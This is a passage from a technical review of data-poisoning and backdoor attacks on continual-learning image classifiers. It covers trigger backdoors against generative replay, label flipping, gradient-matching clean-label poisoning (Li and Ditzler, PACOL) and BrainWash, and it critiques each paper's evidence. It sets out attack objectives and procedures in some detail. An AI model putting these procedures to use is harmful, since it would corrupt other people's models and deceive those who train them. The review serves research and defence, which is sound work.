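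Against deep generative replay (DGR), the attacker needs a different source of images. While a DGR model learns task 5, it also trains on generated images of task 1, most of them correctly labelled. If the only triggered images came from task 5, the new solver could learn to keep the old labels for images like those of task 1 and to label images like those of task 5 as 0 when they have a frame. These two rules are compatible. A triggered image from task 1 would partly fit both, and the digit might well affect the prediction more than the faint frame. Umer and Polikar call this a "natural defense" against an attacker who doesn't know that the model uses replay.

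The solution is to add the frame to images from task 1 itself and hide them in the later task's data. The solver then trains on task 1 images without the frame, labelled correctly, and similar images with the frame, labelled 0, so again only the frame accounts for the different labels.

The attack can succeed even when the marked images have far less weight in the loss than the replayed ones. At the fifth task, the current data have one fifth of the weight, and evenly replayed images of task 1 have another fifth. If 1% of the current data are marked, the marked images have about 0.2% of the weight, a hundredth of what the clean images of task 1 have. The attack still works because the clean images never contain the frame and so provide no evidence against the false rule. Umer and Polikar didn't report what happens when the attacker marks only images from the current task, so the claim that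 replay would resist this simpler attack is untested.

The 2022 procedure is harder to carry out because the attacker must still have images from task 1 four tasks later. In the 2021 procedure, the attacker prepares the marked images while task 1 is current and adds the same set to each later task.

It also makes the poison easier to notice. On Split MNIST, the attacker has to put images of 1 into a task that otherwise contains only 8s and 9s, and the wrong digit is visible even if the trigger frame is imperceptible. In the class-incremental setting, the label is out of place too, since 0 isn't one of the classes that the last task introduces. Checking labels against the task's class list would catch it, and the defence in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check. On Rotated MNIST in the domain-incremental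 setting, all ten labels are legitimate, but anyone who looked at the examples would still find 7s labelled 0.

If nobody makes those checks, the attack also works in the class-incremental setting. With only the last task poisoned, DGR's accuracy on task 1 fell from 73% to 8% on Rotated MNIST and from 84% to 43% on Split MNIST. The 43% is close to the 46% the model would score if it recognised every unmarked 0 and labelled every triggered 1 as 0. The model also misclassified some clean 0s, which accounts for the difference.

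### Photographs and weak baselines

The 2022 paper extends the attack to Split SVHN and Split CIFAR-10 in the domain-incremental setting. Umer and Polikar used a watermark because a frame of fixed brightness would show up on a colour photograph. They made a copy of the image with its border set to 1, multiplied the copy by 0.01 and added it to the original. The attacker poisoned only the last task and added the trigger to test images from the second class of task 1.

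| Dataset and learner | Task 1, no attack | Task 1, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split SVHN, DGR | 63 | 14 | 98 |
| Split SVHN, DGR with distillation | 55 | 15 | 100 |
| Split CIFAR-10, DGR | 81 | 40 | 99 |
| Split CIFAR-10, DGR with distillation | 80 | 34 | 100 |

Umer and Polikar calculated the success rates to confirm that the triggered images received the intended label. But with only two classes, any triggered image that is misclassified receives the intended label, so the rates show only that the model almost always misclassified these images.

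The learners also performed poorly before the attack, particularly on SVHN. If task 1 pairs 0 with 1, as is usual, its test set has almost three 1s for every 0, and a model that always answered 1 would score about 75%. Plain DGR scored 63%. Given the class sizes, it must have misclassified between 15% and 50% of the 1s without an attack or trigger. The attack therefore increased misclassification by between 48 and 83 percentage points, which is a large effect but less than the 98% success rate.

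The CIFAR-10 results are firmer evidence, since both unattacked models classified at least 80% of task 1 correctly. On the next three tasks they classified only 60% to 69% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Umer and Polikar didn't attack DGR on either photographic dataset in the class-incremental setting because DGR already fails there without an attack.

The paper describes the other tasks as unaffected, which is roughly right, though DGR on SVHN lost between one and four points on each of tasks 2 to 5. The attacked scores are averages over ten runs with standard deviations, but the unattacked scores have no standard deviations, so readers cannot tell whether losses of that size come from the poison or from ordinary variation between runs.

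### Forgetting or a backdoor

Umer and Polikar present this as forgetting and compare it to human false memory, in which misleading information after an event distorts what a person remembers of it. The model likewise learned task 1 correctly and was then given misinformation in later training. They do not attribute human psychology to the network, but they argue that the attacker can make it forget any task and control how much it forgets.

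Later training causes this failure, as it does in catastrophic forgetting. Before the poisoning, the model would probably have classified a 7 with a barely visible frame as a 7, but afterwards it classifies the same image as a 0. If forgetting were measured only on triggered images, the usual formula would give a large value.

But the analogy fails for clean images. In 2020 the attacked models still scored 97.97% on clean images from task 1 under the sustained attack and 98.05% under the acute one. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so even without a control run, the loss on these images was at most about two percentage points. The 2020 attack therefore caused almost no forced forgetting, although its sustained version reduced accuracy on triggered images to about 39%.

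The claim that the attacker controls the amount of forgetting supports the same conclusion. Umer, Dawson and Polikar varied this amount by putting the trigger on more or fewer test images, while the model's parameters stayed the same. Marking 50% of the images instead of 10% lowers the average score without changing what the model has learned about task 1.

The evidence from 2021 and 2022 is incomplete because Umer and Polikar reported clean accuracy under attack for tasks 2 to 5, but for task 1 they marked every test image outside the target class. A score of 10% on Rotated MNIST could come from a backdoored model that recognises clean images and classifies every triggered one as 0, or from a model that has lost task 1 altogether and classifies every task 1 image as 0, with or without a frame. Testing the attacked models on unmarked task 1 images would distinguish the two.

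A backdoor is still a much more likely explanation for the Rotated MNIST results. Accuracy on clean images from the other four rotations barely changed, and it would be odd for a 1% poison to destroy the model's knowledge of upright digits but not of tilted ones.

The published CIFAR-10 figures allow a partial check. Half of task 1's test images were aeroplanes without the trigger, and half were cars with it. The overall accuracy and attack success rate imply that, under attack, DGR recognised about 79% of the aeroplanes and DGR with distillation about 68%. Without an attack, the two models averaged 81% and 80% over both classes. The 68% might reflect some real forgetting, but the paper gives no figures by class, and the model may have been worse at aeroplanes than at cars even without the attack.

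Other researchers distinguish backdoors from forgetting in different ways. Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, accept that the earlier attacks create a "false memory", but they set out to cause forgetting without a trigger at test time and without placing old-task images in the new data. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, separate the two more sharply. They write that a backdoored classifier fails only on examples containing the trigger, and that an attacker on a continual learner generally can't add the trigger to test images. They also claim that theirs is the first poisoning attack to promote catastrophic forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Ditzler's work from the year before. Even without that work, the claim would be wrong if backdoors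 like Umer and Polikar's counted as forgetting.

At test time, the trigger activates a rule that the network learned in training. Umer's dissertation *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2023), which also proposes a defence, describes the effect as "deliberate forgetting of a specific class at test time", but a network can't forget anything once its parameters stop changing.

To use the trigger, the attacker must be able to mark the model's inputs. Umer and Polikar suggest that an attacker could make an autonomous vehicle read a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign. But their trigger runs around the edge of the whole image, so a sticker on the sign couldn't reproduce it. The attacker would have to alter the image after the camera captures it, or design another trigger.

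### No clean training after the poison

In all three papers the attacker poisons the last task. Even the sustained and short-term attacks of 2020 continue to the end of the sequence. The model therefore never trains on a clean task between learning the trigger and being tested on it.

The experiments therefore can't support a recurring claim in the papers that the attack uses a learner's ability to retain knowledge against it. They show that the model learns the false rule, but not that it retains the rule. The 2022 abstract also states that an attacker can introduce the trigger "at any point in time", but that paper's experiments all introduce it at the end.

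Umer and Polikar regard an attack on the first task after the model has learned all the others as the hardest case for the attacker. It is hard because the poisoned data are as far as possible from the target task, and the learner has had four tasks to build up its protection of old knowledge. But the attacker avoids the risk that later updates will erase the trigger. Also, no later solver trains on images from a generator trained on the poisoned data.

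Papers differ on whether a backdoor survives training on later tasks. Guo and colleagues illustrate a static trigger that is planted in task 1 and has stopped working by task 3, while Lin and colleagues argue that a regularisation penalty may preserve a backdoor once the protected parameters contain it.

The 2020 results hint indirectly that a trigger's effect can last through training on later tasks. Both attacks poisoned the last task, but the sustained attack also poisoned earlier ones. Accuracy on triggered images was 39% after the sustained attack and 85% after the acute attack. If training on each new task had completely erased the trigger's effect, the two attacks should have done similar damage. Some effect of the earlier poison apparently lasted, but the poison in each new task could have reinforced it. A direct test would poison only task 2, train on clean data for tasks 3 to 5,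 and measure accuracy on triggered images from task 1 after each.

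## Forcing forgetting by altering the new task's data

A trigger is useless to an attacker who can't alter the model's inputs after deployment. To lower accuracy on ordinary images from an earlier task, that attacker has to influence how the model learns a later one. The attacks below alter the later task's training data so that learning it changes the parameters in a way that lowers accuracy on the earlier one.

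### When two gradients oppose each other

Let $\mathcal{L}_A$ be the loss on the old task A and $g_A$ its gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the batch the model is now learning. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$, and the old task's loss changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_A(\theta-\eta g)-\mathcal{L}_A(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\, g_A\cdot g .$$

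The step lowers task A's loss if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, explain ordinary catastrophic forgetting this way. Conflict between the gradients arises by chance in normal training, but an attacker creates it deliberately.

Take a model with two parameters and an old-task loss of $\mathcal{L}_A = 2\theta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2$. At $\theta = (0.5, 1)$ the loss is 1 and its gradient is $(2, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on three different batches has these effects:

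| Batch | Gradient | Inner product with $g_A$ | Predicted change in A's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | +0.040 |
| Poisoned | (−2, −1) | −5 | +0.500 | +0.585 |
| 95% clean, 5% poisoned | (0.85, −1.95) | −0.25 | +0.025 | +0.058 |

The predictions are slightly too low because they ignore the curvature of the loss. Poisoning 5% of the batch produces 5% of the predicted damage per step, but the damage adds up over thousands of training steps because each step pushes in the same direction.

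The approximation obscures a difficulty for the attacker, which is that $g_A$ is close to zero when training on A has just finished, so no direction does much harm at first. Starting from the optimum at $(0, 0)$, the fully poisoned step moves the parameters to $(0.2, 0.1)$ and raises A's loss by only 0.085. But A's gradient there is $(0.8, 0.1)$, and a second identical step raises the loss by another 0.255. The attacker therefore needs the poison to keep moving the parameters in the same direction as the model changes.

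### What the EWC penalty limits

EWC adds $2\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})$ to the gradient of each parameter. This term is zero at the start of the new task, so it doesn't resist the first poisoned step at all. It grows as the parameter moves away, and it balances a constant poisoned gradient $g_i$ when

$$\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i} = -\frac{g_i}{2\lambda F_i}.$$

In the example, suppose the importances are $(4, 1)$, matching the curvature of A's loss, and the poison contributes a constant gradient of $(-2, -1)$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the parameters stop at $(0.5, 1)$ and A's loss is 1. If $\lambda = 5$, they stop at $(0.05, 0.1)$ and the loss is 0.01. A strong penalty can contain the attack, but it restrains the clean gradients equally, so the model learns the new task less well.

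The penalty also treats each parameter separately. Suppose A's loss depends on the square of the sum of 100 weights, and training on the new data moves each weight by the same small amount $d$. The sum changes by $100d$, so the damage is proportional to $10{,}000\,d^2$. EWC adds 100 separate terms of $d^2$ to get $100\,d^2$, which underestimates the damage by a factor of 100.

EWC doesn't protect the weights from pixels that are always black in the old task's images. These weights probably help a trigger, but an attacker can't use them to force forgetting because they have no effect on clean images of the old task. Forced forgetting requires changing parameters that the old task uses, and EWC protects those most strongly.

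Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse what such penalties can guarantee over long task sequences. In a simplified linear case where the poison is bounded and averages to zero, the attacker's contribution to the error bound of an EWC-like penalty shrinks as tasks accumulate. If the attacker poisons a fixed proportion of tasks with perturbations that don't average to zero, such as those computed to push in a chosen direction, then for some problems no penalty of this type can guarantee convergence. The theorem concerns average error over all tasks, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy one chosen task will lose.

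Strengthening the penalty doesn't always reduce the damage, either. When Pawlak and colleagues raised their learner's regularisation strength from 1 to 10, the relative drop that poisoning caused on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1, while the drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. A likely reason is that the stronger penalty preserved more of the old tasks in the clean run, which left more for poisoning to erase. Their attacker used ordinary image corruptions such as blur, so the result may not hold for data crafted against a particular task.

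### Label flipping

The simplest way to create an opposing gradient is to put images from the target task into a later task's data with false labels. With two classes, the opposition is exact. Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability it gives the correct class. Then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct label}} = -(1-p)\,\nabla m,
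\qquad
\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{false label}} = p\,\nabla m .$$

The gradient from the mislabelled image points in the opposite direction and is $p/(1-p)$ times as large. If the model is 99% confident in the right answer, one mislabelled image initially has as much effect as 99 correctly labelled copies. A model that has learned the old task well is therefore especially sensitive to the first mislabelled images.

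For tasks with more than two classes, *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) adds a random number to the class number and wraps around at the end of the list. With ten classes numbered from 0, for instance, adding 3 to the label 7 gives 0. The attacker needs no access to the model and does no optimisation, but must have images from the target task.

A small amount of altered data can be enough to make a model fail on an earlier task. Liu and Ditzler added images from task 1, with their labels flipped, to the data of tasks 4 and 5. When these images made up 1% of the data, DGR's accuracy for the first task fell from 93% to 50% on Rotated MNIST and from 87% to 23% on Split MNIST. At 5%, its accuracy for the first task of Split MNIST was 4%. The benchmark's description suggests that the model was choosing between two labels. If so, a model that had lost the task would score about 50%, and a score of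 4% means DGR could still tell the digits apart but had learned to swap their labels.

DGR's vulnerability is surprising, because it keeps rehearsing task 1 with mostly correct labels. As in Umer and Polikar's attack, poison that makes up 1% of the fifth task's data has only about a hundredth of the weight of the replayed images of task 1. If the solver couldn't distinguish the flipped images from the replayed ones, it should still favour the correct label. It may be able to distinguish them, because the flipped images are real and the replayed ones come from a generator. The test images are also real, so a solver that learned to give real images the false labels would misclassify them. The poison in task 4 may also have corrupted what the model replayed during task 5. Liu and Ditzler didn't separate these effects.

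Kluss and Bunzel create a similar conflict with data from a future task. In one of their attacks, they replace all the images of the current class with images of a later class but keep the labels the same. The model might learn 9s labelled as 2 and later see 9s labelled as 9. On a class-incremental version of CIFAR-10, this increased forgetting by up to about 25% in three learners. But they measured forgetting on the task whose images had been replaced, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can make a model forget an earlier task it learned from clean data.

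### Li and Ditzler: the same gradient with correct labels

Flipped images are easy to recognise, because they come from the wrong task and have the wrong labels. Li and Ditzler wanted the same effect from images that belong to the current task and keep their correct labels. Ideally, the attacker would choose the poison that maximises the loss on the target task after the victim has finished training. That would require a full training run for every candidate, so they instead choose poison whose gradient resembles the gradient that flipped images would produce:

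$$\max_{X^{\text{adv}}}\;\cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(X^{\text{adv}},Y_{\text{new}}),\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(X_{\text{target}},Y_{\text{false}})\Big).$$

Here $X^{\text{adv}}$ are the altered images of the new task and $Y_{\text{new}}$ their true labels. The attacker

1. takes a batch of images from the target task, gives them false labels and computes the resulting gradient, without ever inserting these images into the training data;
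2. takes a batch from the new task and computes its gradient with the correct labels;
3. adjusts the new images' pixels to increase the cosine similarity between the two gradients;
4. repeats the adjustment 240 times and puts the altered images into the new task's data.

The nominal limit on the change to any pixel is 25.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a tenth of the range. The attacker needs the model's current parameters, the new task's data and the target task's data, but not EWC's importance values. After each task, the attacker uses the updated model to prepare poisoned data for the next. Preparing 500 images takes about 1.8 seconds on a GPU, so access is a much greater obstacle than computing time.

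In their experiments, the target was always task 1, and the attacker poisoned 5% to 20% of every later task. The benchmarks were Rotated MNIST, with five tasks, and MNIST Fellowship, which has three tasks of ten classes each: handwritten digits, then pictures of clothing, then Japanese characters. Li and Ditzler call the second benchmark task-incremental, but it doesn't fit van de Ven and Tolias's definition of that setting, because the network has a single output layer for all three tasks and isn't given the task's identity.

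The table gives final clean accuracy on task 1 in per cent, averaged over five runs. Both attacks use 10% poison.

| Benchmark and learner | No attack | Clean-label attack | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, EWC | 66.7 | 56.3 | 4.8 |
| Fellowship, online EWC | 69.4 | 59.2 | 2.6 |
| Fellowship, SI | 66.0 | 60.8 | 3.8 |
| Rotated MNIST, EWC | 73.2 | 68.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotated MNIST, online EWC | 67.5 | 59.1 | 25.0 |
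| Rotated MNIST, SI | 59.0 | 48.9 | 27.0 |

Since the model learned task 1 before any poisoning, the difference from the clean run is a fair estimate of forced forgetting. The clean-label attack caused 5 to 10 points of forced forgetting, less than the natural forgetting in the same learners. A network of this size normally reaches about 98% on plain MNIST, the first Fellowship task, so EWC lost around 30 points even without an attacker.

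More poison did more damage. At 20%, SI's accuracy on the first Rotated MNIST task fell to 44.8%, 14 points below the clean run, while EWC's fell only 6 points, to 67.1%. (The 20% results for EWC and online EWC on Fellowship are identical to the last digit for all three tasks, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC was more robust on Rotated MNIST because it keeps separate importance values for each past task. The evidence for this is weak. EWC lost as much as online EWC on Fellowship at 10%, and the attacker changed pixels in steps almost five times as large for EWC as for the other two. The different penalty weights are another possible cause.

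The attack is meant to leave other tasks unaffected. It nearly did so on Fellowship, where 10% poison changed accuracy on the other two tasks by less than 2.5 points. On Rotated MNIST, however, SI's accuracy fell by 7 points on task 2 and 3 points on task 3. The attacker's objective does not protect the other tasks, and the model presumably uses many of the same parameters for digits at different angles, so the damage would be expected to spread.

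### PACOL: less poison and less access

Liu and Ditzler, who describe the 2022 paper as their own previous work, developed the attack into PACOL (Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learners). The main change is when the attacker computes the gradients. Li and Ditzler match them only at the model's parameters before the new task, but those parameters soon change. The PACOL attacker trains a copy of the model on the poison, recomputes both gradients at the new parameters, adjusts the images again and repeats. This should keep the poison working at different stages of the victim's training.

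On the MNIST benchmarks, PACOL minimises the squared distance between the gradients, which matches their size as well as their direction. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, it still uses cosine similarity, which compares only direction. The pixel limit is 25.5 out of 255 against EWC, online EWC and SI, and 16 out of 255 against DGR. The attacker poisons 1% to 5% of tasks 4 and 5 and again targets task 1.

PACOL comes in three versions. The white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and the target task's training data. The grey-box and black-box attackers have neither, but they have other images from the same distribution as the target task and use them to train a substitute model. The grey-box attacker knows the victim's architecture, while the black-box attacker doesn't and uses a different architecture for the substitute.

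The next table shows percentage accuracy on task 1 with 3% poison. Rotated MNIST is domain-incremental. Liu and Ditzler call the split benchmarks task-incremental, though again the model isn't given the task's identity.

| Learner and dataset | No attack | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, black-box | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotated MNIST | 63.2 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 41.1 |
| Online EWC, Rotated MNIST | 64.8 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 41.9 |
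| SI, Rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 49.3 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| DGR, Rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 22.4 |
| DGR, Split MNIST | 87.1 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 8.9 |
| DGR, Split SVHN | 71.0 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 20.1 |
| DGR, Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 71.9 |

Having the victim's parameters seems to help the attacker surprisingly little. The black-box attack did slightly more damage than the white-box attack in four of these seven rows, and most of the differences are within the margins of error. Liu and Ditzler conclude instead that the white-box attack does the most damage.

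With 1% poison, several effects are too small to distinguish from chance. EWC scored 63.2% on Rotated MNIST without the white-box attack and 59.7% with it, and the 95% intervals overlap. DGR's drop on Split MNIST, from 87.1% to 71.9%, is far outside the 95% intervals.

The regularisation results also come from weak learners. Without an attack, EWC scored only 66% on the newest Rotated MNIST task, compared with 90% in the 2022 experiments. Its penalty weight was 5,000 instead of 750, which may have left it too rigid to learn the later rotations. The DGR results on the two MNIST benchmarks are more persuasive because the unattacked models performed well and the drops under attack are clear.

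PACOL's side effects resemble those of the earlier attack. In the white-box tests with 3% poison, DGR's accuracy on the other four tasks of Split MNIST changed by less than two points. On Rotated MNIST, its accuracy fell four points on task 2 but rose about two and a half on task 5.

### Damage against visibility

In the white-box comparison above, the target task lost between three and nine times as many points under label flipping as under PACOL. The likely reason is that flipped labels produce larger gradients that last longer. A confident model has a large error on an image with a flipped label, and it can fit that label only by giving up the right answer. A slightly altered image with its correct label causes a smaller error, and the model may be able to learn it without forgetting anything, after which the image's gradient fades. Neither paper measured how the gradients changed during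 the victim's training, so this explanation is an inference.

PACOL's advantage is that its poison looks like legitimate data, since an altered 8 is still an 8 with the correct label. Liu and Ditzler call the changes imperceptible, and in most of their tests automatic filters caught PACOL's images less often than images with flipped labels. But the limit on the changes when attacking regularisation methods is more than three times the brightness of Umer and Polikar's faint frame. Noise that strong could be visible on MNIST's black backgrounds, and the paper reports no test with human reviewers.

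The 2022 paper's evidence for stealth is even weaker. Li and Ditzler show that clean and altered images lie close together on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data. This kind of map discards most of the information in the images, including differences a detector might use.

### Han and colleagues: protecting the other tasks

*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach to attacking EWC and SI. A regularisation-based learner usually can't revisit old data, so it can't track its accuracy on each earlier task, and an attack that damages only one task may go unnoticed.

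Their attacker adds noise to the new task's images. The noise comes from an autoencoder, a network that takes an image as input and outputs another of the same size. The objective combines a term for harming the target task with a distillation term, which is meant to preserve what the model has learned about the remaining tasks. Li and Ditzler's objective has no distillation term. The noise limit is 0.2, twice Li and Ditzler's if both use the same pixel scale.

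This attack requires the most access of those described here, since the attacker needs the model trained so far and data from all the tasks. Han and colleagues report lower accuracy on the chosen task, but on Split MNIST the effect is small and the learners already performed poorly without an attack. Pawlak and colleagues classify the experiments as task-incremental, which is hard to reconcile with that poor baseline because van de Ven and colleagues found that EWC scored 99% on Split MNIST in that setting. The evidence that the attack precisely targets the chosen task would be stronger on a benchmark where the learner retained all its tasks when not attacked.

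### Does the attacker need data from the old task?

All of these attacks use data from the earlier task they target. Label flipping puts the old images into the new data. Li and Ditzler's attack and PACOL use them only to compute the gradient that the poisoned data is made to imitate, so someone inspecting the poisoned dataset wouldn't see them. The attacker in Han and colleagues' paper also needs data from other tasks.

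Pawlak and colleagues consider these threat models unrealistic because the attacker needs access to several tasks, the trained model, or both. The objection is strongest for Li and Ditzler's version, in which the attacker must obtain the model after every task and insert new poison before the next round of training. This suggests that the attacker is an insider or that the learner publishes each update. Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, could also provide this access because, as Liu and Ditzler note, participants receive the model's parameters.

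The black-box results weaken the objection, because an attacker with similar images and a substitute model did about as much damage as one with the victim's parameters and original data. Anyone can photograph common road signs, but a substitute dataset may be impossible to collect if the target task is diagnosing a rare disease from one hospital's scans. Even then, a company that supplied the original scans might still have copies. The substitute images in the experiments came from the same benchmark as the victim's data, so the results don't show how well the attack works when the two sets differ in camera, lighting or population.

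The attacker must also control enough of the new data. On Rotated MNIST, if each task uses all 60,000 training images, the tested range of 1% to 20% means altering 600 to 12,000 images per task. A supplier that provides all of a task's data could alter that many. An outsider who can alter only a few examples in a large collection is much less likely to succeed, particularly if the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for old-task data, but the attacker must still have the trained model.

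## Forcing forgetting without the earlier data

A continual learner usually discards old data, so an attacker who arrives late may find no old images to copy or imitate. Label flipping and PACOL need such images, but two other attacks don't. In BrainWash, Abbasi and colleagues reconstruct a substitute for the old data from the trained model. Pawlak and colleagues give their attacker only the images of a single task, without the old data or the model.

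### Recovering substitute data from the model

The BrainWash attacker has a model that has learned tasks 1 to $T-1$, and the clean data for task $T$, which the victim will learn next. The attacker doesn't know which continual-learning method the victim uses or how strongly it penalises change. The main experiments use a task-incremental setting. Shared layers with parameters $\theta$ turn an image into features, and each task $t$ has its own output layer, or head, with parameters $\psi_t$.

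The first step is model inversion, which uses a trained classifier to generate inputs that resemble its training data. For each old task, the attacker

1. counts the outputs of the task's head to find out how many classes it had;
2. draws a random set of labels $\hat y^i$ from those classes;
3. adjusts the pixels of a set of artificial images $x^i$ until the model assigns each one its label.

Many images that look nothing like photographs would satisfy the third step, so the attacker adds two penalties:

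$$\{\hat x^i_t\}=\arg\min_{\{x^i\}}\;\sum_i \mathcal L(x^i,\hat y^i;\theta^*,\psi^*_t)+\sum_i R_{\text{prior}}(x^i)+\alpha_f R_{\text{feat}}(\{x^i\},\theta^*).$$

Asterisks mark parameters learned from clean data. $R_{\text{prior}}$ discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and very large pixel values, both of which are rare in natural images. $R_{\text{feat}}$ grows as the feature statistics of the artificial images move away from those the network stored during training. Many image classifiers store these statistics in batch normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance of the features passing through them. Common implementations weight recent batches most heavily, so after many tasks the running averages probably describe the latest data better than the first task's.

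### The two-level optimisation

The attacker now has labelled stand-ins for every old task and looks for noise $\delta_i$ to add to each image of task $T$. The outer problem is to make the model as bad as possible on the stand-ins:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j}\mathcal L\big(\hat x_t^{\,j},\hat y_t^{\,j};\tilde\theta(\delta),\psi_t^*\big)\qquad\text{with }\|\delta_i\|_\infty<\epsilon .$$

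The limit $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The parameters $\tilde\theta(\delta)$ come from the inner problem, which represents the victim's training on the altered data:

$$\tilde\theta(\delta),\tilde\psi_T(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta,\psi_T}\sum_i\mathcal L(x_T^i+\delta_i,\,y_T^i;\theta,\psi_T).$$

This is a clean-label attack because the labels stay correct. The old heads $\psi^*_t$ don't change while the model learns task $T$, so all the damage must come through the shared layers. The inner problem has no penalty for changing old parameters, since the attacker doesn't know which penalty the victim uses. The attacker designs the noise for plain sequential training and hopes it also works on a learner protected against forgetting.

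Solving the inner problem exactly would mean repeating the victim's whole training run for every adjustment to the noise, so Abbasi and colleagues replace the run with a single gradient step. Each time, they reset the shared layers to $\theta^*$ and give the new head random values, so the noise can't depend on one particular starting head.

This shortcut ties BrainWash to the gradient conflict behind the earlier attacks. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_\delta$ the shared layers' gradient on the poisoned data, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $H$ the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the old tasks' loss, then after one step

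$$\mathcal L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*-\eta g_\delta)\approx\mathcal L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_\delta+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_\delta^{\top}Hg_\delta .$$

The middle term favours noise whose gradient opposes the old tasks' gradient. But model inversion produces images on which the model's loss is low, so $g_{\text{old}}$ should be small and the last term may matter more. That term is large when the poisoned gradient is large and points in directions where the old loss curves steeply. EWC's importance values approximate this curvature, so the noise would tend to move parameters that EWC strongly protects. Abbasi and colleagues don't analyse their attack this way, and the expansion holds only for small steps.

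### Reckless and cautious attackers

The attacker described so far is "reckless" and doesn't care whether the model learns task $T$. A victim who checks the newest task's accuracy might notice that something is wrong. The "cautious" attacker therefore subtracts a second term from the outer objective:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_j\mathcal L\big(\hat x_t^{\,j},\hat y_t^{\,j};\tilde\theta(\delta),\psi_t^*\big)-\beta\sum_i\mathcal L\big(x_T^i,y_T^i;\tilde\theta(\delta),\tilde\psi_T(\delta)\big).$$

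The new term is the poisoned model's loss on clean images of task $T$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the attacker keep it lower. The cautious attacker avoids noise that would cause more forgetting but also stop the model from learning the new task.

### Damage to five learners

Abbasi and colleagues tested both versions on five regularisation-based learners, each tuned to its best penalty strength. Besides EWC, they used

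- memory aware synapses (MAS) and Riemannian Walk (RWALK), which estimate parameter importance in other ways;
- AFEC, which lets the model drop old knowledge that hinders new learning;
- ANCL, which uses an auxiliary network to balance old and new learning.

All used ResNet-18, a standard image network much larger than the networks in most of the MNIST experiments. CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (84×84-pixel photographs in 100 classes) were each split into ten tasks, and tinyImageNet (64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes) into twenty.

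The table shows results for $\epsilon=0.3$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, when the attacker alters the whole last task. The first number in each cell is forgetting, the average fall in accuracy on old tasks since the model learned each one. The number in brackets is accuracy on clean images from the last task. The random-noise column is a control in which the researchers added unoptimised uniform noise within the same limit.

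| Learner | Dataset | Clean data | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | CIFAR-100 | 5.2 (68.3) | 12.2 (57.5) | 24.7 (42.2) | 29.1 (25.5) |
| | miniImageNet | 3.9 (56.8) | 14.6 (58.0) | 27.9 (32.2) | 34.4 (22.5) |
| | tinyImageNet | 0.4 (53.0) | 7.3 (44.6) | 28.4 (11.6) | 25.9 (16.2) |
| AFEC | CIFAR-100 | 2.9 (65.6) | 14.4 (52.4) | 24.2 (49.0) | 24.6 (36.9) |
| | miniImageNet | 1.3 (53.3) | 15.1 (37.9) | 27.6 (22.8) | 38.2 (13.2) |
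| | tinyImageNet | 1.3 (51.6) | 13.5 (34.0) | 26.2 (15.0) | 27.8 (14.8) |
| ANCL | CIFAR-100 | 0.1 (81.5) | 3.6 (68.5) | 6.2 (53.8) | 30.4 (44.3) |
| | miniImageNet | 1.8 (74.5) | 7.3 (59.0) | 14.6 (38.0) | 14.1 (21.4) |
| | tinyImageNet | 1.7 (73.4) | 3.4 (51.8) | 10.7 (37.2) | 16.0 (22.8) |
| MAS | CIFAR-100 | 1.8 (62.6) | 9.6 (67.5) | 22.8 (50.7) | 17.9 (45.0) |
| | miniImageNet | 6.7 (54.6) | 18.8 (48.8) | 39.8 (22.6) | 38.4 (16.4) |
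| | tinyImageNet | 1.1 (59.4) | 8.0 (46.8) | 25.5 (37.8) | 28.0 (22.6) |
| RWALK | CIFAR-100 | 6.0 (70.1) | 25.5 (48.8) | 32.5 (47.0) | 21.6 (53.5) |
| | miniImageNet | 5.6 (66.3) | 22.6 (38.0) | 21.4 (37.4) | 27.4 (22.4) |
| | tinyImageNet | 14.1 (40.6) | 29.8 (21.2) | 33.5 (26.6) | 33.3 (25.8) |

The reckless attack caused 12 to 37 points more forgetting than the clean run, which is a large but not total loss. If EWC's accuracy on earlier CIFAR-100 tasks had peaked near the 68% it reached on a clean last task, it would have finished at about 39%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

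Abbasi and colleagues identify ANCL and RWALK as the most resistant learners on miniImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, ANCL forgot more than any other learner under the reckless attack, though it forgot almost nothing on clean data.

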